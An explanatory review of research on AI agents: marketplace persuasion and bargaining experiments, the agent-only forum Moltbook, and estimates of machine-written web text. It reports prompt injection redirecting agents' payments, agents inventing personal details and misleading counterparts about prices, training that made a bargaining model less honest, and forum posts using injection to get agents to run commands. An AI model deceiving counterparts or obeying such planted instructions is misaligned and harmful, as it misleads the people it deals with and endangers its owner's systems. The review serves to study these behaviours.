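Experiments have produced conflicting results on how easily sellers can persuade agents with false or empty claims. In Magentic Marketplace, some restaurants claimed fake awards, invented happy customers or warned of food poisoning at rivals. Others planted instructions for the customer's agent, a tactic called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while prompt injection could redirect all payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models. But *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that appeals to authority succeeded 73% of the time with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about as often as a 15% price advantage would. Claims of popularity worked 51% of the time and claims of scarcity 12%.

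The difference may be due to the task. Agents in Magentic Marketplace had a list of requirements and could ask whether a restaurant met them, so an award was irrelevant. An agent that has to recommend one of several similar products has less information to distinguish them, so an expert's endorsement can easily determine its choice.

### False statements in negotiations

Agents also make false statements without being told to deceive. In Project Deal, one agent was arranging a free day with a colleague's dog. It apologised for its slow reply by writing that "life got busy with moving into my new place", and mentioned a new chair. Anthropic describes these details as made up and suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online. They did no harm, and the outing went ahead. But the other agent had no way to tell the invented details from the true ones in the same conversation, such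 as the condition of a bicycle.

Claims about prices are more likely to be self-serving. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain with copies of themselves over cheap groceries. Each agent had a private limit, the worst price it could accept. In some negotiations, one side knew both limits, while the other knew its own and only a range for its opponent's. One seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price".

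GPT-5.2, itself one of the five models, rated the honesty of the better-informed agents on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness). All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for misleading but technically true statements. Their opponents were a little too trusting. Other AI judges gave different scores but ranked the results in nearly the same order.

This dishonesty wasn't profitable. The side with less information got between 58% and 70% of the gains, although theory predicts that the better-informed side should get most of them. The less-informed agents opened beyond the other side's limit in about two-thirds of negotiations, while the informed ones made more moderate opening offers and conceded more. For example, suppose a seller can accept $1.00 for a bag of rice and a buyer can pay $2.00. The buyer doesn't know the seller's limit and might open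 below it, at $0.90. The seller knows both limits and opens at a moderate $1.60. If they then concede at the same rate, they meet at $1.25, and the buyer gets three-quarters of the gain.

Training can make deception more profitable. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own bargaining profit, and it got better deals and became less honest. When they trained a buyer and a seller together, both became more aggressive and prices moved in the seller's favour. Total gains fell below those of the untrained agents, which in this game can happen only when more negotiations end without a deal. The result comes from one small model, but any company that trains an agent only to get its customers better prices would be rewarding the same behaviour.

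## Moltbook: observing a forum built for agents

Moltbook is an online forum whose rules let only AI agents post. Its agents write a lot but rarely hold conversations. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 59.6% of posts from the forum's first 40 days got no comments. When a post did get comments, the post's author never joined the thread 91.4% of the time. Unlike in the marketplace experiments, anyone can send an agent to Moltbook. This lets researchers watch agents with different owners in public, but it also means they have to guess who or what wrote each post.

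Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on January 28, 2026. It works much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and thousands of topic communities. Within days it became famous for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and called for an end to humanity. Meta bought it on March 10.

### The wake-up cycle

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that stays active on its owner's computer and lets a language model use files, messaging apps and other tools. A screenshot of Moltbook's home page on programmer Simon Willison's blog shows how an agent joins. The owner tells the agent to read an instruction file on Moltbook's website. The agent signs up and sends back a link, and the owner claims the agent with a public post on X.

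The instruction file includes a step for adding Moltbook to the agent's recurring tasks. OpenClaw has a timer, called the heartbeat, that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It reads the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next wake-up. Moltbook originally set the check-in interval at four hours and cut it to 30 minutes on February 5.

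Moltbook's operators can change behaviour across the forum by editing one file, because the agents all fetch the same checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files with activity before and after each edit. On February 8, new rules limited what an agent could do in its first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around March 1, a new checklist told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Other things, such as the number of new agents, were changing in the same weeks, but it is hard to find another explanation for drops this large.

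Instructions outside the checklist seemed to have less effect on agents. Early files recommended upvoting good contributions, yet 97.3% of comments never got an upvote. The researchers conclude that agents ignore advice until it becomes an explicit step. The evidence that agents follow advice once it becomes a step is thin, since the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% after upvoting was added to the checklist.

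Owners also shape their agents by writing the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and favourite topics. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) calls this "delegated agency". Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes an agent that reminds its owner of Islamic prayer times and writes on the forum like a Muslim jurist. Another prolific agent promoted a messaging app that its user had built. The blog attributes the promotion to excessive loyalty, "maybe with a side of direct human puppeteering".

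### How many agents there are

In early February Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found that outsiders could access the forum's database, which showed that about 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each. By June 6 the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents, but only 206,839 (about 7%) had a verified owner. Registering takes one automated request, so a short script can create thousands of agents that never write anything.

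Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 106,916 X accounts linked to agents and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms, because all but eight accounts controlled exactly one agent. This seems to contradict Wiz, but Wiz counted every registration, including agents without a linked X account. One person can also open many X accounts, so finding one agent per account doesn't rule out bot farms. The typical owner's account had no followers, and 71% had neither a picture nor a description.

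Other evidence suggests that some people run many agents. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook's first nine days and found signs of coordination, such as numbered names, simultaneous activity or duplicate text, in 13.7% of agents. The number of people behind Moltbook therefore remains unknown.

Far fewer agents write than register. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro et al., 2026) reports that 183,565 accounts had ever posted or commented, based on all the data that could be collected up to July 31. Only 45,507 had ever commented. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) found posts from 3,479 accounts over 15 days in April and May. The busiest tenth of these accounts wrote 78.1% of the posts, or about 30 a day per account.

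| What the figure counts | When | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | Early February | 1.5 million | Moltbook |
| Their owners | Early February | About 17,000 | Wiz |
| Registered agents | June 6 | 2.9 million | Moltbook |
| Agents with a verified owner | June 6 | About 207,000 | Moltbook |
| Accounts that had ever posted or commented | July 31 | 183,565 | Di Ciocco and colleagues |
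| Accounts that posted within 15 days | April 19 to May 3 | 3,479 | Cha and Kim |

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, gives the most recent count: over 4 million posts, 19 million comments and about 185,000 active agents since the forum opened. Di Ciocco and colleagues had counted 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments by the end of July. If the two datasets are comparable, agents added at least 11,000 posts a day between the two counts. That is slightly below the spring's rate of about 13,500 and less than a tenth of the February peak of nearly 149,000. The number of accounts that had ever been active barely rose. Moltbook is still busy mostly because a small group of existing accounts keeps posting.

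### Li's timing method

Nobody outside Moltbook can see whether a post came from an agent acting on its own, an agent following a direct order or a person pretending to be an agent. In the first days, account names were also unreliable. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that outsiders could post as any agent on the site. Wiz's Gal Nagli could also rewrite existing posts, according to Fortune (2026).

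Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents from people by the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who tells an agent to post does so whenever it suits them. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

If an agent posts five times, with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, the mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.7 hours. Its score is the standard deviation divided by the mean, or 0.18. Another agent posts five times with gaps of 10, 20 and 30 minutes and then 15 hours. Its mean gap is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6.4 hours, so it scores 1.6. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous.

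The data covered the forum's first two weeks. Of 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had posted at least five times, enough for Li to score them. The method classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

The low cut-off probably misses many agents that follow their schedule perfectly, because the checklist lets an agent wake up and decide not to post. If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability *p* each time, its expected score is:

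√(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups scores about 0.71, which is ambiguous under Li's method. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to score below 0.5.

Accounts can also score above 1.0 without human involvement, because Moltbook changed the recommended interval in the middle of Li's study. For example, an agent that posts at every wake-up might have ten gaps of four hours before the change and forty gaps of half an hour after it. Its mean gap would be 1.2 hours and the standard deviation 1.4 hours, for a score of 1.17. The method would classify this agent as human-influenced even though it always posted on schedule.

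Li's results for shorter periods suggest that this matters in practice. From February 7 to 10, the method classed 39.3% of active accounts as autonomous, more than twice the share for the full two weeks. The share was 9.2% just before and during a shutdown in early February, and 47.9% just after it. Because the estimate varies so much with the dates chosen, it is a poor guide to how many agents were actually acting alone.

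Li uses that shutdown as the main check on the method. Moltbook went offline after the database leak and cancelled every agent's login key. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li takes this to mean that the human-operated agents came back first. But owners had to reconnect every agent by hand, so an early return may show only that the owner was paying attention. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes instead that the scheduled agents resumed first. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

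Li also traced six themes that made Moltbook famous and found that none began with an account the method classed as autonomous. Three began with irregular accounts and one with an ambiguous account, while the method could not classify the other two originators from their timing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, there is about a 51% chance that four picked at random would include no autonomous account. The phrase "my human", which appeared in many early posts, is a better clue. Moltbook's own instruction file included a suggestion to share something "you helped your human with today", so the agents did not need to invent the phrase.

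### Irregular but too fast for people

Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same measure to the 100 most active agents still writing in early March. Using a cut-off of 0.7, they classed 99 of them as irregular. Yet these accounts typically left less than four minutes between actions, and often less than one. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person types that fast, so irregular timing doesn't necessarily mean that a person is prompting the agent.

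Li used only posts and included every account with at least five of them, while Zerhoudi and colleagues combined posts with comments and looked only at the most prolific accounts. An agent may post on schedule but comment in bursts, working through a whole feed in a few seconds. The second study shows that the method can't identify human involvement from irregular timing alone, but because the data differ, it doesn't show that Li misclassified the typical account.

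Such speeds also raise doubts about whether a language model was involved. A simple script can send prepared messages through Moltbook's programming interface, and 10a Labs found that people can get past the test meant to keep them out. The company identified two spam campaigns that produced thousands of posts in short bursts, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute.

Zhang and colleagues found that activity on the forum also peaks during the North American and European working day, and took this as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. That is plausible, but OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine, so owners closing their laptops at night would produce the same pattern.

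Regular posting is therefore reasonable evidence of a scheduler, and extremely fast posting is strong evidence of automation. Irregular posting at ordinary speeds is little evidence either way. A better test would need data from accounts whose owners recorded which posts they asked for, and Li acknowledges having none.

### Shallow threads and repeated text

Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments in the first nine days replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. Only 4.1% of the links between agents were reciprocal, meaning that each agent had replied to the other. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% reciprocity over 40 days, and Li found 1.1% in an incomplete sample of comments.

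These papers compare their results with figures of 20% to 60% for human networks, but some of those figures count mutual follows, which take one click, rather than replies. Di Ciocco and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying the same measures to Moltbook and to six months of Reddit from 2008, when Reddit had just begun letting users create communities. Moltbook had more comments per post (5.5 against 2.9), but its accounts answered each other less often than Reddit users did, and more of its exchanges ran one way, from one account to many others.

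De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that a few agents and posts get most of the activity, as on human forums, and that attention to a post fades over time in a similar way. But a feed that favours new and popular posts could produce both patterns even if no agent read anything carefully.

Much of the text is repetitive. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64.1% of posts in the largest community were short coded messages for creating units of a cryptocurrency. Those messages made up about 40% of all posts on the forum. In the largest operation that Zhang and colleagues found, someone posted the same message of this kind 2,411 times under 136 names.

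Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected in the forum's first days, nearly all of them on February 5. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a common operator. Their share later fell to 0.5%. However, Li's sample holds only 11.6% of the comments posted in the two weeks, and the four accounts' 131,399 known comments are about 3% of the full total.

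Three of the same four accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. This casts doubt on one of that paper's more alarming findings, that posts attacking or manipulating other agents scored six times as high as ordinary posts. The top four posts scored between about 586,000 and 731,000, although the dataset then contained only 27,269 agents, and they account for more than half of the total score of all attack posts. In the later data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, no post had more than 7,858 upvotes. The huge scores probably came from vote manipulation, which Moltbook seems to have cleaned up, so they are weak evidence of what agents like.

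Content on Moltbook is less varied than on Reddit. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared post titles by meaning and found that Moltbook's communities differed less from each other than Reddit's did and contained a narrower range of content. Posts on Moltbook also drifted away from the topics in their communities' names. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that AI and technology was the most common topic in about 80% of communities, including the one for philosophy, and that the travel community had no posts about travel.

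Claims on Moltbook are also hard to trace to an outside source. Of 971,325 links in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 58% led to Moltbook itself or to ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for OpenClaw agents. Wikipedia and the main archive of scientific preprints together received 0.18%.

False posts would meet little resistance, though none of this measures how many posts are true. A classifier found disagreement in only 0.01% of the relations between messages, but it was trained on human debates and social media, so it may miss some disagreement between agents. Downvotes were also rare, appearing on 1,084 of 6.7 million comments.

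### Toxic, manipulative and malicious posts

10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and flagged 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Manipulative posts made up 12.88% of all posts, and toxic posts, such as insults and harassment, made up 3.7%. The manipulative category includes flattery, appeals to fear and hostility towards humans, and the company warns that it may be too broad. When experts checked about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about this category.

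The most reliable figure is the 1.48% of posts classed as malicious, because a security expert reviewed the posts flagged in that category. They include scams and attempts to steal login details or get agents to run commands or install untrusted software. Some use prompt injection. At that rate, an agent that reads 50 randomly chosen posts has about a 53% chance of seeing at least one malicious post.

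Zerhoudi and colleagues reported higher rates, with 27.6% of items in one of the three categories and 7.2% malicious. They included comments and labelled each item by its similarity to posts that people had already classified. This method labelled nearly half of all economic content as malicious, so it may not reliably distinguish scams from ordinary talk about tokens. Ten accounts produced a fifth of everything it flagged, which means a forum-wide percentage can change a lot when a few accounts start or stop posting.

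It is much less clear how often these posts succeed. Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9% of responses to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, while 17% discussed the post as a philosophical question. A compliant comment doesn't prove that the agent did anything on its owner's computer, and an agent could follow a malicious instruction without commenting. Researchers would need records from the owners' machines to find out.

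### Whether the crowd reasons better than one agent

Human groups can sometimes solve problems that none of their members could solve alone. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether Moltbook's agents do this. They had their own agents post questions on the forum and then stay out of the discussion. (This is a different team from the one-author timing study.) The hardest task used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems from many fields.

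Agents on the forum ignored 98.4% of the questions. At least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. Answering alone, GPT-5.2 got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. The researchers chose these models because they were among those OpenClaw agents used most.

Only 35 questions got comments, and on these the gap was small. Commenters found the right answer to four of the questions, and whole discussions arrived at it for three. GPT-5.2 answered five correctly and Claude seven. With so few questions, chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers also removed direct answers from the comments and gave the rest to nine models as hints. Three models did better, five did worse and one stayed the same. Three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, often just praise for the question.

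A second task tested whether agents could combine information. The researchers posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems, and other agents they controlled supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. For example, a post might ask for a basketball player's total points over four years, with one comment giving her games per year and another her points per game. Moltbook's agents ignored 93 of the problems. They made 12 attempts at the other ten, and 11 were correct.

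In the third task, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and continue the count. Of 50 such threads, 35 received no reply. The other 15 received 17 comments in total, 6 of which continued the count correctly.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents' main problem is lack of participation, and the arithmetic results support this. The test shows much less about how well agents would reason together if they did take part. Agents had no reason to answer, and the test questions got replies far less often than ordinary posts, about 40% of which got comments in the forum's first weeks. The accounts that posted the questions may be part of the reason. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's reputation score was the best predictor of whether a post got a response, so questions from little-known accounts would be less likely to get answers.

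Moltbook also had far fewer active agents than the paper assumes. The paper describes it as a society of more than two million agents and concludes that scale alone doesn't produce collective intelligence, but Cha and Kim found only 3,479 accounts posting in a two-week period that began just before the paper appeared. Most of the two million probably never saw the questions.

### What carries over to other settings

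Moltbook's shallow threads are probably weak evidence of how agents behave when they have a job to do. The agents in Project Deal haggled readily because their instructions were to buy and sell. Moltbook's checklist for agents included looking around and perhaps writing something, but for the first month it didn't include checking for replies to their own posts. The shallow threads are therefore at least partly a result of the instructions. Most of the data also comes from models available in early 2026 and from owners who wanted to try a novelty, so the percentages are a poor guide to how shopping or office agents behave now.

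The effect of the shared checklist is more likely to apply elsewhere. Agents with thousands of owners changed their behaviour together because they fetched their instructions from one server. A company that runs personal agents for millions of people could cause a similar shift with a single update, which shops or websites might see as a sudden change in demand. It would then be a mistake to count those agents as independent customers, or their agreement as independent confirmation.

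Moltbook's registration figures are also a reason for caution about the reported size of other agent networks. Moltbook had 2.9 million registered agents in June, but about 3,500 accounts had posted during a two-week period a few weeks earlier. Sign-up totals for commercial agents may be less inflated, since an account usually belongs to a customer.

Personal agents that read email or web pages are also exposed to prompt injection. Such attacks are easy to count on Moltbook because everything there is public. Those counts can't show how common the attacks are in private inboxes, where senders have different targets and mail providers filter out some attacks.

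## Web samples: how much text is machine-written and whether quality has fallen

Between a third and a half of newly published English web pages show signs of machine writing, but there is little good evidence on whether the web as a whole has become less accurate. The evidence comes from samples of web pages, which researchers run through AI text detectors that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Researchers sometimes also test the pages for accuracy and variety. Unlike traffic logs, these samples show how much machine-written text an agent could come across, but they don't show which pages agents read.

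### Four estimates and what they count

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, has the lowest estimate. It found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. The pages came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. Many pages in a Common Crawl snapshot are older than ChatGPT. Among the sampled pages published after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI use.

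That second figure is less certain. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than shops and restaurants do.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also used Common Crawl, but included every language and analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots. It estimates that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

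In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied new websites. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled English pages that the Internet Archive, a digital library, had saved for the first time, taking at most one page per site. By the first half of 2025, about 35% of the sampled pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted. A page can be years old when the Archive first saves it, so the share among new pages may have been higher.

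Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) gives the highest estimate, that 49.9% of new English articles in the first quarter of 2026 were written mainly by AI. Graphite, a marketing agency, selected 55,400 dated articles and lists of at least 100 words from Common Crawl, so the sample excludes product pages and company home pages.

Counting articles gives more weight to sites that publish a lot. Suppose one site publishes 900 machine-written articles, and 100 bloggers each publish one article they wrote themselves. Then 90% of the articles are machine-written, but they all come from about 1% of the sites. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) counted sites instead and found that language models had written most of the content on 4.3% of them. Among sites that first appeared in its data in 2024 or 2025, the share was about 10%.

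| Source | What it counted | When | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, in all languages | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, one page each | First half of 2025 | 35% |
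| Graphite | New English articles and lists | January–March 2026 | 49.9% |

These four studies all used detectors from Pangram Labs, the company that checked the conference papers and reviews, so their results are not fully independent. Graphite also used two other companies' detectors, which showed a similar trend. The studies also count some text that a person wrote and a model edited, so a high share doesn't mean models wrote all of those pages unaided.

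### Correcting for detector errors

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves unflagged. The share of all pages that it flags is therefore:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

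Suppose models wrote 100 of 1,000 pages, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 80 of the 100 machine-written pages and, by mistake, 45 of the other 900. That makes 125 flags, or 12.5% of all pages. The formula recovers the true share:

(0.125 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10

As with bot detection, false alarms matter most when the target is rare. A detector with 90% specificity would flag 10% of pages as machine-written even if people had written all of them.

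Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction with separate error rates for different kinds of page. To estimate specificity, they ran Open Pangram, a free Pangram detector, on pages from before 2022 and treated nearly all flags as mistakes, because language models wrote very little of the web then. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. Pangram's newer commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, which supports treating the free version's flags as errors.

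Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it requires text known to be machine-written, and ordinary web pages are rarely labelled that way, so Visokay and colleagues used test collections. Open Pangram detected between 66% and 100% of the English machine-written text, depending on the collection, but only 36% of the text in other languages. Their estimate of 17.0% for pages without English is therefore much less reliable than their estimate for English pages.

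The study's margin of error for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, is also too narrow. It assumes that the detector's specificity, the share of human-written pages it correctly identifies, changed only once after 2021. When the researchers let specificity change gradually in a smaller trial, the final share came out between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. A rise in flagged pages could mean that models are writing more of the web or that the detector is making more mistakes on human writing, which could happen if people pick up phrases that chatbots often use.

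In the latest snapshots, a second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram had flagged, so the amount of machine-written text remains uncertain. Bestvater and colleagues counted typical AI phrases and punctuation, and found that em dashes were about twice as common as in 2023 and that the use of words such as "delve" had more than doubled. Both changes fit a rise in machine writing, but people imitating it would also contribute.

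### Why the same detector gave 10% and 24%

Bestvater and colleagues also used Open Pangram, so their much lower figure of 10% needs an explanation. Their sample was entirely English, so the closest comparison is with the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages, which makes the gap larger.

Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for detector errors, but this explains little of the gap. In their data, Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which implies a specificity of about 99%. Visokay and colleagues' tests put its sensitivity to fully machine-written English text at about 72.5%. With these values, the corrected share is:

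(0.10 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.725 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.126

The choice of text probably matters more. Bestvater and colleagues ran the detector on all the text in the body of each page, which can include menus and legal notices. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first and dropped pages where it was shorter than 500 characters, which excluded 42% of captured pages across their snapshots. If a page has 300 machine-written words and 700 words of menus and notices, the first method mostly tests the menus and notices.

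Visokay and colleagues calculate that, without these steps, the detector would have flagged roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's figure of 10%, but 10% falls below the range, so part of the gap remains.

Different cut-offs may account for the rest. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Bestvater and colleagues counted texts scoring at least 0.2, a cut-off they chose to match the results of a commercial Pangram model. Visokay and colleagues chose a cut-off at which the detector flagged 1% of human-written test texts. At that cut-off, it flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022, several times the rate in the Pew data.

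The higher estimate for English pages is that models wrote or edited 32.8% of them. If a third of the pages are older than ChatGPT and human-written, models must have written or edited about 49% of the newer ones. That is close to Graphite's figure for articles but well above the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found a year earlier. For English pages with a substantial amount of text, 10% is probably too low, and a third is plausible but may be somewhat high.

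### Where machine-written pages are

Machine-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how well-linked those sites are, and divided the ranking into six tiers.

Machine-written text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which has only about 900 sites, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The share was 27.5% in the bottom tier, which covers 90% of sites. The bottom two tiers include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. Together they hold 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the increase since December 2021.

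The gap barely changes after adjusting for language, page length and type of web address. The share also differed by type of address, at 29.5% for .com pages and about 6% for .edu and .gov pages. Bestvater and colleagues found the same pattern, with lower rates for all three.

American newspapers show a similar divide. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles from summer 2025 through an AI detector, which flagged 9.1% as partly or fully AI-generated. The rate was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

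Someone who browsed the web by following links would therefore see less machine-written text than a random sample of pages contains, because links lead disproportionately to well-linked sites. But people and agents often start from a search engine or an answer engine, which could favour or avoid machine-written pages.

A high share of machine-written text on small sites may also matter less for accuracy than it seems. A hair salon owner who asks a chatbot to write her home page still supplies the prices and opening hours and can notice mistakes in them. A health guide from a site that publishes hundreds of unchecked articles is more worrying, but these estimates count both pages equally.

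### Whether growth has levelled off

Graphite reports that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* interprets this as a limit to machine-generated writing, at least for now. But Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of all pages has grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 points a year between February 2023 and January 2025.

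Both can be right, because the machine-written share of the whole web lags behind the share among new pages. Suppose new pages replace a fifth of the web each year, and half of the new pages are machine-written. If 10% of all pages are machine-written at the start, the share will be 18% after one year, 24% after two and 30% after three, even though the share among new pages hasn't changed. The increase gets smaller each year, so if 50% really is a limit for all kinds of pages, growth across the web should slow.

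The plateau could also be partly due to detectors missing machine-written articles. Graphite tested its detectors on unedited articles from three recent models, and each detector missed less than 2% on average. Publishers can edit such articles or tell the model to avoid typical AI phrasing, so detectors may miss more of them in practice. Graphite instead suspects that the plateau occurred because publishers found that machine-written articles do badly in search results.

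### Six tests of quality

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the quality of new websites changed as machine-written text spread. They turned six common beliefs about AI and the internet into measurements, such as the share of factual claims that were false, and calculated the correlation between each measurement and the AI share from month to month. A correlation of 1 means two series rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means they move in exactly opposite directions. They also asked 853 US adults, in three groups of about 300, whether they agreed with the beliefs.

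| Belief | Measurement | Correlation with AI share | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | Similarity of pages' meaning | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| More artificially cheerful writing | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| More false information | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| Fewer links to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
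| Longer text with less content | How far a file-compression program can shrink the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| One uniform style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

Only the first two correlations are statistically significant. The sample covers about 33 months, and with *n* months a correlation has to be larger than this to reach significance:

*t* ÷ √(*t*² + *n* − 2)

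For 33 months, *t* is 2.04 and the threshold for a significant correlation is about 0.34. The test would miss a true correlation of 0.34 about half the time. A true correlation would have to be about 0.47 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The four results without a significant correlation are therefore compatible with modest effects.

The two significant results have the opposite problem, because the AI share rose over most of the period and would correlate with almost anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025. Comparing month-to-month changes would be a stricter test. Comparing machine-written and human-written pages directly is also better, and Dolezal and colleagues did this for similarity and tone.

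The difference in tone is the clearer of the two. Machine-written pages had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. Part of this difference may come from the type of page, since a hotel's website is usually more cheerful than a news report, whoever writes it.

### Accuracy

The accuracy test used too few claims to detect even a fairly large problem. GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people each checked the claims from five pages. That gives at most 1,250 verdicts, or about 38 a month.

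If 10% of claims on human-written pages and 20% on machine-written pages were false, the overall error rate would rise from 10% to 13.5% as the machine-written share rose from zero to 35%. With 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by about five points in either direction. The expected correlation would therefore be about 0.2, well below the threshold of 0.34. The measured correlation was slightly negative, which makes a very large rise in errors unlikely, but a moderate rise could easily have gone unnoticed.

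The test also counted a claim as false only if the checker found reliable evidence against it. Checkers could instead choose "not enough evidence". They would probably choose this for an invented quotation from a local shopkeeper, although inventing such details is a typical mistake of language models.

Russell and colleagues compared newspaper articles and found invented claims in 41% of those a detector labelled as AI-generated and 5% of those it labelled as human-written. The AI-generated articles came disproportionately from small papers, which may have fewer editors to catch mistakes, so AI may not explain the whole gap. Pangram Labs, which has an interest in such findings, took part in the study.

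This result doesn't necessarily contradict the web-wide test. About 5.2% of the newspaper articles were fully AI-generated. If 41% of those and 5% of the rest contained invented claims, the overall rate would be about 7%, compared with 5% if people had written everything. AI-generated articles could therefore be much more likely to contain invented claims even though the average article has become only slightly less reliable.

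### Diversity and sourcing

Dolezal and colleagues measured similarity with a model that turns each page into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Pages with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean unrelated, pairs of machine-written pages scored 0.0701 on average, and pairs of other pages scored 0.0526. Machine-written pages therefore scored a third higher, but two random pages still had very little in common.

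The effect on the web as a whole is even smaller. If 35% of pages are machine-written, about 12% of random pairs consist of two machine-written pages. If all other pairs have a similarity of 0.0526, average similarity rises by 4%.

Text length may also have affected the result. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured how similar they were to one another at each length. With one embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 words. With a second model, more like the one Dolezal and colleagues used, average similarity stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Even that range is wider than the difference in similarity between machine-written and other pages.

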